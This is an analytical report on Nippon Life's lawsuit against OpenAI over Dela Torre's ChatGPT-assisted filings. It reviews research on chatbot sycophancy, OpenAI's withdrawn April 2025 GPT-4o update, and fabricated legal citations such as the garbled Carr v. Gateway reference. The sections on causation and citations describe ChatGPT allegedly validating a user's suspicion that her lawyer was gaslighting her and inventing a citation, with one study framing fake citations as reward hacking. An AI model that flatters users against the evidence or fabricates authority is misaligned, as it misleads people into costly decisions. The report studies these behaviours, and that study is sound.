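Press and law-firm accounts give no outcome for the second lawsuit and report no dismissal, fine or limit on Dela Torre's filings. The law firm Houston Harbaugh wrote in the summer of 2026 that her attempts to reopen the matter had failed, but it described only the February 2025 ruling.

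The second lawsuit was probably still open then, because the court was considering whether to reassign the OpenAI lawsuit as related to another case. The local rules in Chicago allow this only if both cases are pending. The benefits lawsuit had been closed since January 2024, so the other case was presumably the second lawsuit.

If so, the lawsuit had lasted at least sixteen months after she added Nippon Life, a surprisingly long time for claims that a release and an earlier dismissal should have ended. Her claims against Davies and Allsup, which she had not obviously released, may explain part of the delay. Changes to her complaint may explain more. The amended complaint that first named Nippon Life is docket entry 8, but Nippon Life cites entries 48 and 180 for her claims against it. She may therefore have rewritten the complaint at least twice more, and each new version would have given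 the defendants more to answer.

Nippon Life mentioned no sanctions, which is some evidence that the court had imposed none by March 2026, since a fine or a filing restriction would have supported its claim that she was abusing the process. Judges in the circuit can impose severe restrictions. In *Support Systems International v. Mack* (1995), the Seventh Circuit barred a man from filing almost any civil paper in the circuit's federal courts until he paid the sanctions he owed. If the judge in the second lawsuit never restricted her, the ordinary remedy for repeated bad filings had not been tried when the insurer sued OpenAI.

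### What became of the arbitration

The result of the arbitration is also unreported. The last known event is Dela Torre's objection of 22 July 2025, and the insurer does not mention a hearing, a decision or a withdrawal.

Nippon Life may have chosen arbitration because the judge in the benefits lawsuit could not enforce the settlement. Under *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994), a federal court that has dismissed a case does not automatically keep the power to enforce the settlement that ended it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York explained in *Mercedes Paredes v. Tesfast LLC* (2025) that a court keeps this power only if its dismissal order expressly retains it or incorporates the settlement's terms. If the order of January 2024 did neither, the insurer needed another forum, and an arbitration clause in the settlement would have provided one.

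The clause could instead have been in the disability policy, but this seems less likely because federal rules restrict compulsory arbitration over disability benefits, and the two sides had fought the benefits lawsuit in court for more than a year.

If the settlement contained the arbitration clause, the blank signature page mattered more here than it had in the motion to reopen. Under *Buckeye Check Cashing v. Cardegna* (2006), an arbitrator usually decides whether fraud or illegality invalidates a contract as a whole. A judge generally decides whether the parties made a contract at all. Dela Torre could have argued that she had never agreed to the terms, and therefore had not agreed to arbitrate. That would have been a reasonable ground for asking a court to stop the arbitration, but it is hard to reconcile with her own description of the settlement as "final and enforceable".

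## Whether ChatGPT's answer changed her course

Many accounts treat ChatGPT as the cause of everything Dela Torre did after Kevin Probst told her she could not reopen her case. In Stanford Law School's essay, the chatbot "validated her distrust", after which she fired her lawyer, tried to reopen the case and filed dozens of motions. That story combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that ChatGPT made her want to reopen the benefits lawsuit, that it turned her against her lawyer, and that it gave her the means to act.

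### Testing the claims against the dates

Dela Torre almost certainly wanted to reopen the settlement before ChatGPT answered her. She raised the idea with Probst on 3 January 2025, at least four days before she could have uploaded his reply to ChatGPT. Nippon Life says only that ChatGPT's help "encouraged and reinforced" her desire to challenge the agreement, which implies that she already had that desire.

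Nippon Life says she began using ChatGPT for legal help "on or about" 7 January but does not say how it knows, so she might have discussed the settlement with ChatGPT earlier, over Christmas, or used it to write to Probst. Her letter went out exactly three weeks before the one-year limit on the grounds she later relied on. That timing may only reflect the anniversary of the settlement, but it would also fit her having already read about Rule 60(b).

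The claim that ChatGPT turned her against her lawyer is more plausible, but most accounts exaggerate what she gave up by dismissing him. Probst and Edward Dabdoub had finished their work when the case closed a year earlier. Courts generally refuse papers that a client files herself while a lawyer still represents her, so dismissing them mainly let her file her own. Probst would not have filed a motion if she had kept him, because he had just told her that the case could not be reopened.

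Whether she stopped trusting Probst's advice matters more. On 3 January she already suspected that the settlement rested on errors or missing documents, which was partly a complaint about her own lawyers' work. If ChatGPT then told her that Probst was manipulating her, it took her from doubting his work to doubting his honesty. A chatbot could plausibly have that effect, but Nippon Life does not say when she dismissed him, so outsiders cannot check even that she did so after the exchange.

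The claim that ChatGPT gave her the means to file has the best support. She filed a structured motion fifteen days after Probst's reply, and Nippon Life says ChatGPT drafted it. The insurer uses the legal phrase "but for" only to argue that she could not have filed so much, so often, without the chatbot. It does not say outright that she would never have filed the first motion without it.

That first motion did not require much, since a person without a lawyer can send the judge a one-page letter and many judges will treat it as a motion. ChatGPT may have supplied the name of the rule in time to meet the deadline. Without it, Dela Torre might have written in February, too late for two of the grounds she used, and lost for that reason instead. ChatGPT may therefore have changed the form and timing of her motion to reopen, but not the result.

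### The missing conversation

Nippon Life paraphrases the "gaslighting" answer without reproducing it. Its complaint includes many pages of screenshots of ChatGPT output but does not present any as coming from Dela Torre's account. At least one shows ChatGPT answering a question that the insurer apparently asked for the lawsuit.

The exact wording of her question is therefore unknown, as are the rest of ChatGPT's answer and anything she had told it about Probst beforehand. Nippon Life writes that ChatGPT "ultimately concluded" that his tactics were gaslighting, which suggests a longer reply that may have contained qualifications. A complaint might describe "this can feel like gaslighting" and "your lawyer is gaslighting you" in the same way.

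Bayles thinks the allegation suggests some inside knowledge. Letters between a client and her lawyer are normally confidential, yet Nippon Life summarises both Dela Torre's letter and Probst's reply. A simpler explanation may be that Dela Torre filed or described the letters in one of her own court papers, along with ChatGPT's assessment of them. If so, the allegation, which is the best-known sentence in the case, could be the insurer's summary of her own account.

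The version of ChatGPT she used is also unknown. In January 2025 the default model was GPT-4o, but paying subscribers could choose others. Nippon Life explains in its complaint that different subscriptions give access to different models, but does not say which subscription she had.

Whether ChatGPT's answer was a bad one depends partly on Probst's letter, which is not public. Gaslighting means manipulating people into doubting their own memory or judgment, and a lawyer who explains that a case is closed is not doing that. If Probst also dismissed a true complaint about a blank signature page, some criticism of his tone might have been fair. The conclusion that he meant to manipulate her is harder to defend, because ChatGPT had only his letter and her side of the story.

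### How a chatbot learns to agree

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate its user, whatever the merits. The usual explanation is the way companies train chatbots. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, "reward signals" score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores reflect accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things.

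A chatbot could tell a client who is upset with her lawyer either that he sounds manipulative or that he is right about the law. If people in her position give the first reply a thumbs-up more often, and that approval counts towards the model's score, training will push the model towards that reply, even if nobody at the company decided that chatbots should side with clients against lawyers.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) says Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. It also describes an experiment in which Laban and colleagues asked ten models "are you sure?" after they had answered. Across seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average.

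But user approval may be only part of the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers publish every stage. Most of the sycophancy was present before any training on people's preferences. On a test of social advice, for example, one model scored 47.5% before training on example answers, 74.5% afterwards, and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

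These results may not apply to ChatGPT, which is far larger and whose intermediate versions OpenAI does not publish. But they offer an explanation for the alleged answer other than Nippon Life's theory that OpenAI built ChatGPT to hold users' attention. A company could produce a flattering chatbot by training it on too many warm, supportive examples, even if it wasn't trying to hold users' attention.

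Dela Torre's question also invited agreement. Asking whether her lawyer was gaslighting her suggested that he was, and ChatGPT had only the evidence she supplied. To answer no, it had to reject the premise of her question. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested eight models on requests for personal advice and found that they accepted the user's framing in 90% of their responses. She might have got a more useful answer by asking whether Probst was right about the law and whether he had left any of her points unanswered.

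*Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research in which phrasing the same input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed how much sycophancy the researchers measured. Nippon Life's paraphrase fits both "Is this gaslighting?" and "He's gaslighting me, isn't he?", and ChatGPT might have answered them differently.

### The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Its first public statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI had concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

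In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

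Although the description closely resembles what Nippon Life alleges, the update came more than three months after Probst's letter. It therefore cannot explain the exchange about gaslighting, the dismissal of the lawyers, the motion to reopen or the decision to add Nippon Life to the second lawsuit. At most it could have affected a few later papers, such as the request for judicial notice that Dela Torre filed on 29 April.

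OpenAI's account is still relevant to January because the earlier version of GPT-4o was presumably released without a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk "for a while", yet as of April the company still had no such test before releasing a model. OpenAI described the earlier version as more balanced, but it was comparing it with an update it had just withdrawn for being sycophantic.

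### Experiments with chatbots that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was at fault in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

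One of the 11 was GPT-4o. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) specify that they used the version of 20 November 2024, which dates from about seven weeks before the alleged exchange and five months before the update OpenAI withdrew. This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the software Dela Torre used, although the researchers accessed GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers instead of the ChatGPT website.

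They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

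| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, approving vs disapproving reply | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

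Neither a friendlier tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects. The effects were stronger in people who saw their adviser as objective, though only one experiment measured this. Dela Torre had some reason to see ChatGPT as objective, because it had no stake in the settlement, while Probst was defending his own work.

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In her case, that point of view would have included the obvious alternative explanation of Probst's letter, that he refused her request because the law did not allow it.

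These findings make it more believable that ChatGPT hardened her against Probst. But Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group. They acknowledge this and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The 1.04-point difference in the live chat might therefore mean that the approving chatbot made people more confident, that the disapproving one made them less confident, or both. Nippon Life's argument depends on the first explanation.

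The conflicts also differed from Dela Torre's. The researchers chose fairly low-stakes disputes for the live chat and asked people about their own behaviour, while she was asking about someone else's. Shortly after the conversation, they measured what people intended to do, which is very different from what someone does in court two weeks later.

### Legal advice from a chatbot and from a lawyer

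Dela Torre had two opinions of the same letter, one from the lawyer who wrote it and one from ChatGPT. For a similar comparison in *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 short questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones from an online forum, and had both GPT-4o and British lawyers answer them. Members of the public read one answer to each question and rated how confident they would feel acting on it, from 1 to 9.

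When the researchers hid who had written the advice, people preferred the chatbot's. Among 50 people, the averages were 7.23 for GPT-4o and 6.74 for the lawyers. In a repeat with another 78, they were 7.08 and 6.82. When a separate group of 50 knew the source, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, 110 people told the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance would predict.

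Dela Torre knew she was asking ChatGPT, so her situation was closer to that of the group who knew the source. That group's results suggest that people trust a chatbot and a lawyer about equally, not that they trust the chatbot more. Equal trust could still cause trouble, because a client whose chatbot contradicts her lawyer is free to choose the answer she prefers.

The experiment leaves out much of what made her case difficult. Participants never saw a lawyer and a chatbot disagree about the same question, and the questions they read were from strangers. The lawyers had never represented the participants, who therefore had no reason to suspect them of protecting themselves. Some of the lawyers' answers contained bad news, but not for the participants rating them. One lawyer, for instance, told a tenant with a dog that one possible defence was "a hard argument to make".

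### Tests of models from 2026

Chatbots still tend to take the user's side. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four models between 30 April and 18 May 2026 on 1,000 quarrels, each told once by the person the Reddit forum had cleared and once from the other side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is agreeing with whoever asks. If Probst had uploaded Dela Torre's letter and asked whether his client was being unfair to him, such a chatbot might have reassured him too.

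Klem and Peters asked each question both on the public website and through the API, the developer service that most researchers use for tests.

| Model | Cleared both sides, public website | Cleared both sides, developer service |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

ChatGPT's website version also accepted the user's framing in about 93% of answers to another 1,000 posts, compared with 63% through the developer service. These figures are less reliable than those in the table, because Klem and Peters had another AI model judge the answers, and it detected the behaviour more often than human checkers did. The answers behind the table were simple verdicts, so they needed no such judge.

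The gap suggests that Cheng and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o through the developer service, could have underestimated what ChatGPT's ordinary users saw. They could also have overestimated it. Klem and Peters describe an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues in which GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the developer service than on the website. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model again on 5 May, while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers. Results from one model are a poor guide to another, and ChatGPT-5.3 did not exist when Dela Torre asked about her lawyer's letter.

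*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) tested ten models on 20 real conflicts, half from work and half from private life. The models validated people more in the private conflicts. A quarrel with one's own lawyer resembles both kinds, since it concerns professional advice but can feel like a betrayal.

In another part of the study, about 1,000 people rated replies that ranged from critical to gushing. They trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most and excessively supportive ones less. This complicates the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people trust an approving chatbot more, because those experiments tested only approving and disapproving replies. If ChatGPT really accused Probst of emotional manipulation without qualification, some readers would have found that less convincing than a milder answer, though we can't tell from an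 average whether Dela Torre was one of them.

### From averages to one person

Cheng and colleagues show that a flattering chatbot can make people surer of themselves, but they cannot show that ChatGPT did this to Dela Torre. An average difference of about one point in the live chat could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that a quarter of the participants moved by four points and the rest did not move.

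One of their results illustrates the problem. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Of every 100 people who read the approving reply, then, 50 did neither, and judging by the other group, about 25 of those would have done neither anyway. Assuming the approving reply made nobody more apologetic, it made the difference for roughly half of the people who did not apologise or admit fault.

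An American civil court generally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A figure of one half would leave the matter evenly balanced, and this figure probably makes Nippon Life's case look stronger than it is, because the comparison is with a chatbot that told people they were wrong. The figure might be smaller if the comparison were with having no chatbot.

The averages still show that a chatbot can sway sensible adults, since ordinary people were swayed in all three experiments. But we can't assume the answer must have changed Dela Torre's mind just because chatbots often flatter people. She had already formed a view about a dispute that had affected her income for years, and she had much more invested in it than a stranger reading about an imagined quarrel.

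### Whether she would have gone ahead anyway

OpenAI's best reply on causation is that Dela Torre would have tried to reopen the case whatever ChatGPT said. She had asked to reopen it before the exchange, and she believed she had a serious grievance about how her lawyers got her signature. People without lawyers were making hopeless attempts to undo old judgments long before chatbots existed.

Her later conduct also suggests that a more cautious answer from ChatGPT might not have stopped her, since a judge's ruling did not. She added Nippon Life to the second lawsuit less than a month after the judge refused to reopen the first. However, by then she had allegedly been using ChatGPT for legal help for about two months, so its encouragement could explain her persistence.

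She also appears to have been open to advice in early January. She waited almost a year after the payment without going to court, and when she did act, she wrote to her lawyer first, a step she could have skipped if she had been determined to file regardless. Probst's reply might have ended the matter if ChatGPT had then told her plainly that he was right about the release. She would have had a second opinion against filing, from a source that, unlike Probst, had no settlement to defend.

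Dela Torre has denied that ChatGPT made her do anything, most directly in July 2026, when she objected to being cast as an "induced victim". Her word deserves some weight because nobody else knows what she was thinking. But people do not always notice this kind of influence. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", even when it was only repeating their own views.

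Nippon Life may not need to show that ChatGPT was the only cause. Illinois courts sometimes ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and more than one cause can meet that test. From the public evidence, it is reasonable to think that ChatGPT strengthened a decision the former claimant was already leaning towards and made it easier to carry out. That evidence gives little basis for saying whether she would have dropped the idea without ChatGPT.

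### The evidence that could settle it

The full record of her conversations with ChatGPT would resolve most of the open questions. It should cover the weeks before and after 3 January 2025 and show the time of each message and the model version used. If she asked how to reopen the case before she asked about gaslighting, ChatGPT's answer about gaslighting probably mattered little. Nippon Life's account would look much stronger if she first asked whether Probst was right and turned to the motion only after ChatGPT had attacked his motives.

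The log would also show whether ChatGPT warned her that the motion was likely to fail, and what she did next. If she ignored repeated warnings and kept asking for a draft, ChatGPT was only writing up what she had already decided to do, but if she said she was thinking of letting the matter go and changed her mind after reading the reply, it influenced her. Her memory settings would matter too, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's saved details and earlier messages, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

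If OpenAI still has the same model, experts could give it Probst's letter and the claimant's exact question a few hundred times. They could then change the wording, or ask on behalf of Probst, and see how often the answer changed. This would show whether the reply was typical of the model or depended on chance and phrasing, but not how the claimant would have reacted to a different reply.

Some of the best evidence may be in records unrelated to ChatGPT. Her message dismissing Probst would have a date and might give her reasons. Any emails to other lawyers in January 2025 would show whether she was looking for someone to take the case regardless of ChatGPT's answer. If she drafted the motion in her own words before she opened the chatbot, Nippon Life would find that draft hard to explain away.

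## How much of the paperwork and its errors came from ChatGPT

Dela Torre's use of ChatGPT is hardly in dispute, since OpenAI told the court that she was entitled to use it as a tool. It is less clear how much of each paper ChatGPT wrote. A litigant can ask a chatbot to fix the grammar in her own draft, or file whatever it writes from a one-line instruction.

Nippon Life alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT "drafted" the motion to reopen, the 30 later papers in the benefits lawsuit and the original complaint in the second lawsuit. For the 57 listed papers in the second lawsuit, it alleges only that they were drafted "with the assistance of ChatGPT". Later accounts do not make this distinction. Kalish describes ChatGPT as writing everything, while the lawyers in Bloomberg Law describe every paper as drafted with ChatGPT's assistance.

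The insurer may have meant nothing by the change of wording. If it did mean something, the choice is odd, because all three papers it reproduces as examples of ChatGPT's work come from the second lawsuit, about which it makes the weaker claim.

Whichever phrase is right, some of the content must have come from her. ChatGPT would not have had information about the arbitration demand or Justin Wax Jacobs's accident unless she described them or uploaded the papers.

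### Style, layout and icons

Nippon Life's weakest evidence is her writing style. The insurer says that the phrasing, tone and "rhythmic structure" of a request she filed on 29 April 2025, and of all her other filings, closely resemble ChatGPT's. It gives no measurements to support this impression. Some resemblance is inevitable, because ChatGPT learned to write motions from other people's motions. It would have been better to compare the filings with something she wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The insurer probably has letters from before then in her claim file, but it doesn't mention comparing them.

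Measuring style to detect AI writing works better on thousands of documents than on one. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored complaints on three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, certain overused words and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints written before ChatGPT existed also scored high, so the study subtracts that earlier rate. This correction doesn't help determine who wrote a particular complaint.

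The layout is better evidence. Two requests for judicial notice from 15 July 2025, docket entries 111 and 112, have small icons in their headings. In entry 112 a "scales of justice" symbol appears beside "Key Findings", and the same symbol appeared beside "Legal Analysis" when the insurer asked ChatGPT a question. Nippon Life concludes that she copied the text and apparently pasted it in. That seems right, because few people would add icons to a court paper by hand. The icons also suggest that she edited the text only lightly, since someone who had rewritten it would probably have removed them.

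The scales symbols in the headings don't show which chatbot was used, since other chatbots also decorate their answers with symbols and scales are the obvious one for a legal heading. A paper without them could still have come from a chatbot.

### The citation to Carr v. Gateway

The April request, entry 47, cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, 944 F. Supp. 2d 602, 609 (D.S.C. 2013). The citation is to a 2013 decision by the federal trial court in South Carolina. Dela Torre described it as an ERISA case in which the judge would not send the parties to arbitration "due to the lack of express court review".

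Nippon Life looked up the citation and found no such case. Page 602 falls within *Barrows v. City of Chattanooga*, which starts on page 596 and concerns overtime pay. Page 609 falls within *Reed v. Procter & Gamble*, which concerns an employee passed over for promotion. Neither case discusses ERISA or arbitration.

The insurer also made citation errors. It dates *Barrows* to 2018, although the volume it cites contains decisions from 2013. In the paragraph accusing ChatGPT of inventing cases, it dates *Park v. Kim*, decided in January 2024, to 2025. These errors are much less serious than hers because a reader can still find both cases, but they show that a wrong detail in a citation doesn't by itself prove that a chatbot wrote it.

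Nippon Life then asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* ChatGPT said it was and gave the same reporter, page and year as Dela Torre had. It too described a ruling about an arbitration clause.

This was a leading question, and chatbots tend to go along with those. ChatGPT might have "recognised" any plausible name, so its agreement that the case existed would have shown almost nothing by itself. The matching details are stronger evidence, because page 602 and the year 2013 can't be inferred from the name. If the insurer typed only the name into a new chat with web search turned off, coincidence is a very poor explanation for the match, and ChatGPT was probably her source.

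ChatGPT could have reached the same answer in two other ways. Nippon Life explains elsewhere in its complaint that ChatGPT takes account of earlier messages in a chat, so it could have repeated the citation if the insurer had already pasted it in. It could also have found Dela Torre's filing online, since free public websites carry many federal court papers. The insurer doesn't give the date, model version or settings for its test.

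An open question would have been more convincing. The insurer could have asked ChatGPT many times for cases in which a court refused to compel arbitration of an ERISA claim, and counted how often *Carr* came up. It could also have asked about a few case names it had made up, to see whether ChatGPT claimed to know those too.

### Her own acknowledgment

The best evidence that Dela Torre used ChatGPT is her own September 2025 filing. In it, she objected to handing over her login details and defended ChatGPT as a tool for people without lawyers, which implies that she had an account and used it for her lawsuits.

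She did not say which papers ChatGPT helped with, or whether she or ChatGPT wrote the sentences. Her statement, the icons and the citation together make it very likely that ChatGPT supplied much of the wording of entries 47, 111 and 112. It is reasonable to suppose she worked the same way on many of the others. The inference is weaker for the papers from January and February 2025 because the insurer shows no examples from those months, but she produced the motion to reopen quickly, which also suggests she used ChatGPT.

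### The real Carr v. Gateway

Nippon Life says the cited case "only exists in Dela Torre's papers and the 'mind' of ChatGPT". Product Law Perspective's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) also says it does not exist, and adds that "numerous filings" contained fabricated citations, though the complaint identifies only this one.

A case called *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* does exist, as Bayles pointed out in May 2026. The Illinois Supreme Court decided it on 3 February 2011. According to the opinion (Garman, 2011), William Carr bought a Gateway computer in 2001 and sued over claims about its processor's speed. Gateway wanted arbitration under a clause that named the National Arbitration Forum, which stopped accepting consumer disputes while the case was on appeal.

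The Federal Arbitration Act lets a judge appoint a replacement when an arbitrator is unavailable. The Illinois court held that a judge may not do so if the choice of forum was integral to the agreement. It found that the choice was integral here, largely because the clause allowed penalties against a party who took a dispute to any other forum, so the agreement to arbitrate failed.

| | Dela Torre's citation | The real decision |
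|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, South Carolina | Illinois Supreme Court |
| Year | 2013 | 2011 |
| Where printed | 944 F. Supp. 2d 602 | 241 Ill. 2d 15, and apparently 944 N.E.2d 327 |
| Dispute | Employee benefits under ERISA | Advertising of a computer |
| Result | No arbitration | No arbitration |
| Reason | No express court review | The named forum had stopped taking consumer cases |

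Midpage's *Carr v. Gateway, Inc* gives the official Illinois citation. The second citation is to the North Eastern Reporter, a commercial series that also prints Illinois decisions. If that citation is correct, even the volume number in Dela Torre's citation came from the real case.

She cited a garbled version of a real case and attached a holding that the court never reached. The insurer is therefore right that no decision matches her citation, but wrong to suggest that the case was entirely invented.

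This helps her only a little. A judge who followed the citation would still have found a dispute about overtime. The real decision would also have been weak support in her court, because in *Green v. U.S. Cash Advance* (2013) the Seventh Circuit allowed a replacement for the same defunct forum and criticised the test that the Illinois court had used. The decision also concerned a forum that had closed, while the American Arbitration Association, which was handling Nippon Life's demand, was still open.

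### How a language model garbles a citation

A chatbot that is not searching a database predicts a citation the same way it predicts any other text. Legal citations follow a strict pattern of name, volume, series, page, court and year, so the model can fill every slot with something plausible and produce a citation that looks just like a real one.

The model may have retained the name, the volume number and the link to arbitration from the real decision. In a federal paper about ERISA, the reporter series "F. Supp. 2d" is a more likely continuation than "N.E.2d". The likely year after "944 F. Supp. 2d" is 2013, because courts decided the cases in that volume that year. Someone who had miscopied the Illinois citation would more likely have left the year as 2011.

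The reference to South Carolina may have a similar origin. The real opinion discusses *Grant v. Magnolia Manor-Greenwood*, in which South Carolina's highest court refused to enforce an arbitration agreement whose named forum had become unavailable. This is a guess that nobody could confirm without examining the model.

Fake academic references can also mix real and invented parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references produced by two older models and found that the invented ones often paired real authors with made-up titles.

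The false holding may have started with Dela Torre's request. If she asked for a case in which a judge refused arbitration under ERISA because the clause provided no court review, ChatGPT might have misstated *Carr* to fit. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that when people without lawyers start from a mistaken legal premise, the model will most likely build on it, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

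Asking a model for citations can also lead it to fabricate more of them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), models given neutral prompts fabricated citations at a rate of about 18% on legal questions, the lowest of any field tested. When the prompt called for citations, the legal rate overtook the academic one, but only on questions for which no correct citation was available. A request for a court filing usually implies a request for citations, and someone with a weak argument may well be asking for support that doesn't exist.

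### Fabricated citations in other cases

Dela Torre's mistake is common. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions involving material that AI invented. Vaquill (2026) reports that it contained 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), from the same month, reports 2,203 matters in one public tracker, 1,264 of them from 2026. The true number must be higher, because a fake citation gets onto such a list only if somebody notices it and the court mentions it.

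The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the models have got worse, since far more people now use them for court papers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested successive ChatGPT models and found that GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its case citations. The best GPT-4o models, from mid-2024, reduced the rate to 1.23%, but more recent models have done worse. *Commit or Abstain?* identifies GPT-5.1 as one of them. The test counted a citation as hallucinated if the case name did not match the cited place in the reporter, so *Carr* would have counted even though a real case has that name.

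Models from 2026 vary widely in how often they invent citations. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 of them on Thai law. The best almost never invented a citation, even when they relied on memory, while the smaller GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 14.9% of cases. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero. American case law is probably harder, because Thai law consists mainly of numbered sections, with far fewer names to confuse.

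Search does not eliminate hallucinations either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That figure is for older tools and includes errors other than inventing cases, such as misdescribing a real one.

All these percentages depend on how the researchers checked the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two versions of a national database of court decisions, built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate was between 15% and 21% with one version and between 0.1% and 1.1% with the other. Many of the references counted as invented were real but missing from the version that gave the higher rate.

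If Dela Torre used GPT-4o, the 1.23% figure still suggests that papers with 100 to 200 case citations would contain roughly one to three bad ones. Nippon Life identifies one, but it does not say how many cases she cited or whether it checked them all. ChatGPT could therefore have written nearly all of her papers even if they contain only one bad citation.

### The other mistakes

Most of her other mistakes show no such clear sign of ChatGPT. She blamed her own lawyers under a rule about misconduct by the opposing party, requested judicial notice of disputed facts, and allegedly sought sanctions without the required warning. ChatGPT could have made all these mistakes, but people without lawyers were making them long before it existed.

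If ChatGPT drafted the papers, it should at least have caught the first error, because the rule includes the words "by an opposing party." But its failure to correct her wouldn't show whose idea the argument was. Nippon Life also doesn't allege that ChatGPT wrote her email misstating the court's ruling to the American Arbitration Association.

### Two studies of AI in federal complaints

Kalish writes that two recent studies found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Neither study quite supports that.

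*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check a random sample of 200 federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. Pangram flagged 1.0% of the complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. But the sample includes complaints written by lawyers, and people without lawyers are underrepresented in the archive it came from. The 18% is also only 36 complaints, so the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 24%.

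Cohen-Sasson did study people without lawyers, using 12,842 of their complaints from civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory". The study flagged 13.9% of the later complaints written without a standard court form, or 9.8% with the forms included, after subtracting the rate from before ChatGPT. Kalish may have been thinking of an unadjusted figure, such as the 406 of 2,317 finished cases without a form (about 17.5%) that the study flagged.

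Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms seem to be rare. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark supporting the detector did not include legal text. The 800 older complaints are legal text, which largely answers this objection. A stronger objection is that AI detectors have wrongly flagged text by people writing in a second language, who may be more common among those without lawyers than in this sample. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has reworded. Cohen-Sasson's method has no measured error rate for individual complaints, though its flags rose along with the number of ChatGPT users.

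Both studies covered complaints, the papers that open a case. Nearly everything Nippon Life objects to came later, so neither study shows how common AI is in motions and requests like hers.

Cohen-Sasson found that the flagged complaints contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The chatbots may have made weak cases look better or encouraged people to file them, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Shah and Levy looked at all cases brought without lawyers and found that outcomes changed little after ChatGPT's release. Judges dismissed about 60% before and 63% after, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

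The number of pro se cases has certainly grown. According to Shah and Levy, they made up about 11% of federal civil filings for two decades and reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, and Georgetown Law points to growing household debt as another possible cause. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that nobody has been able to show whether AI leads to lawsuits that would not otherwise have reached court.

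### Whether she could have filed so much alone

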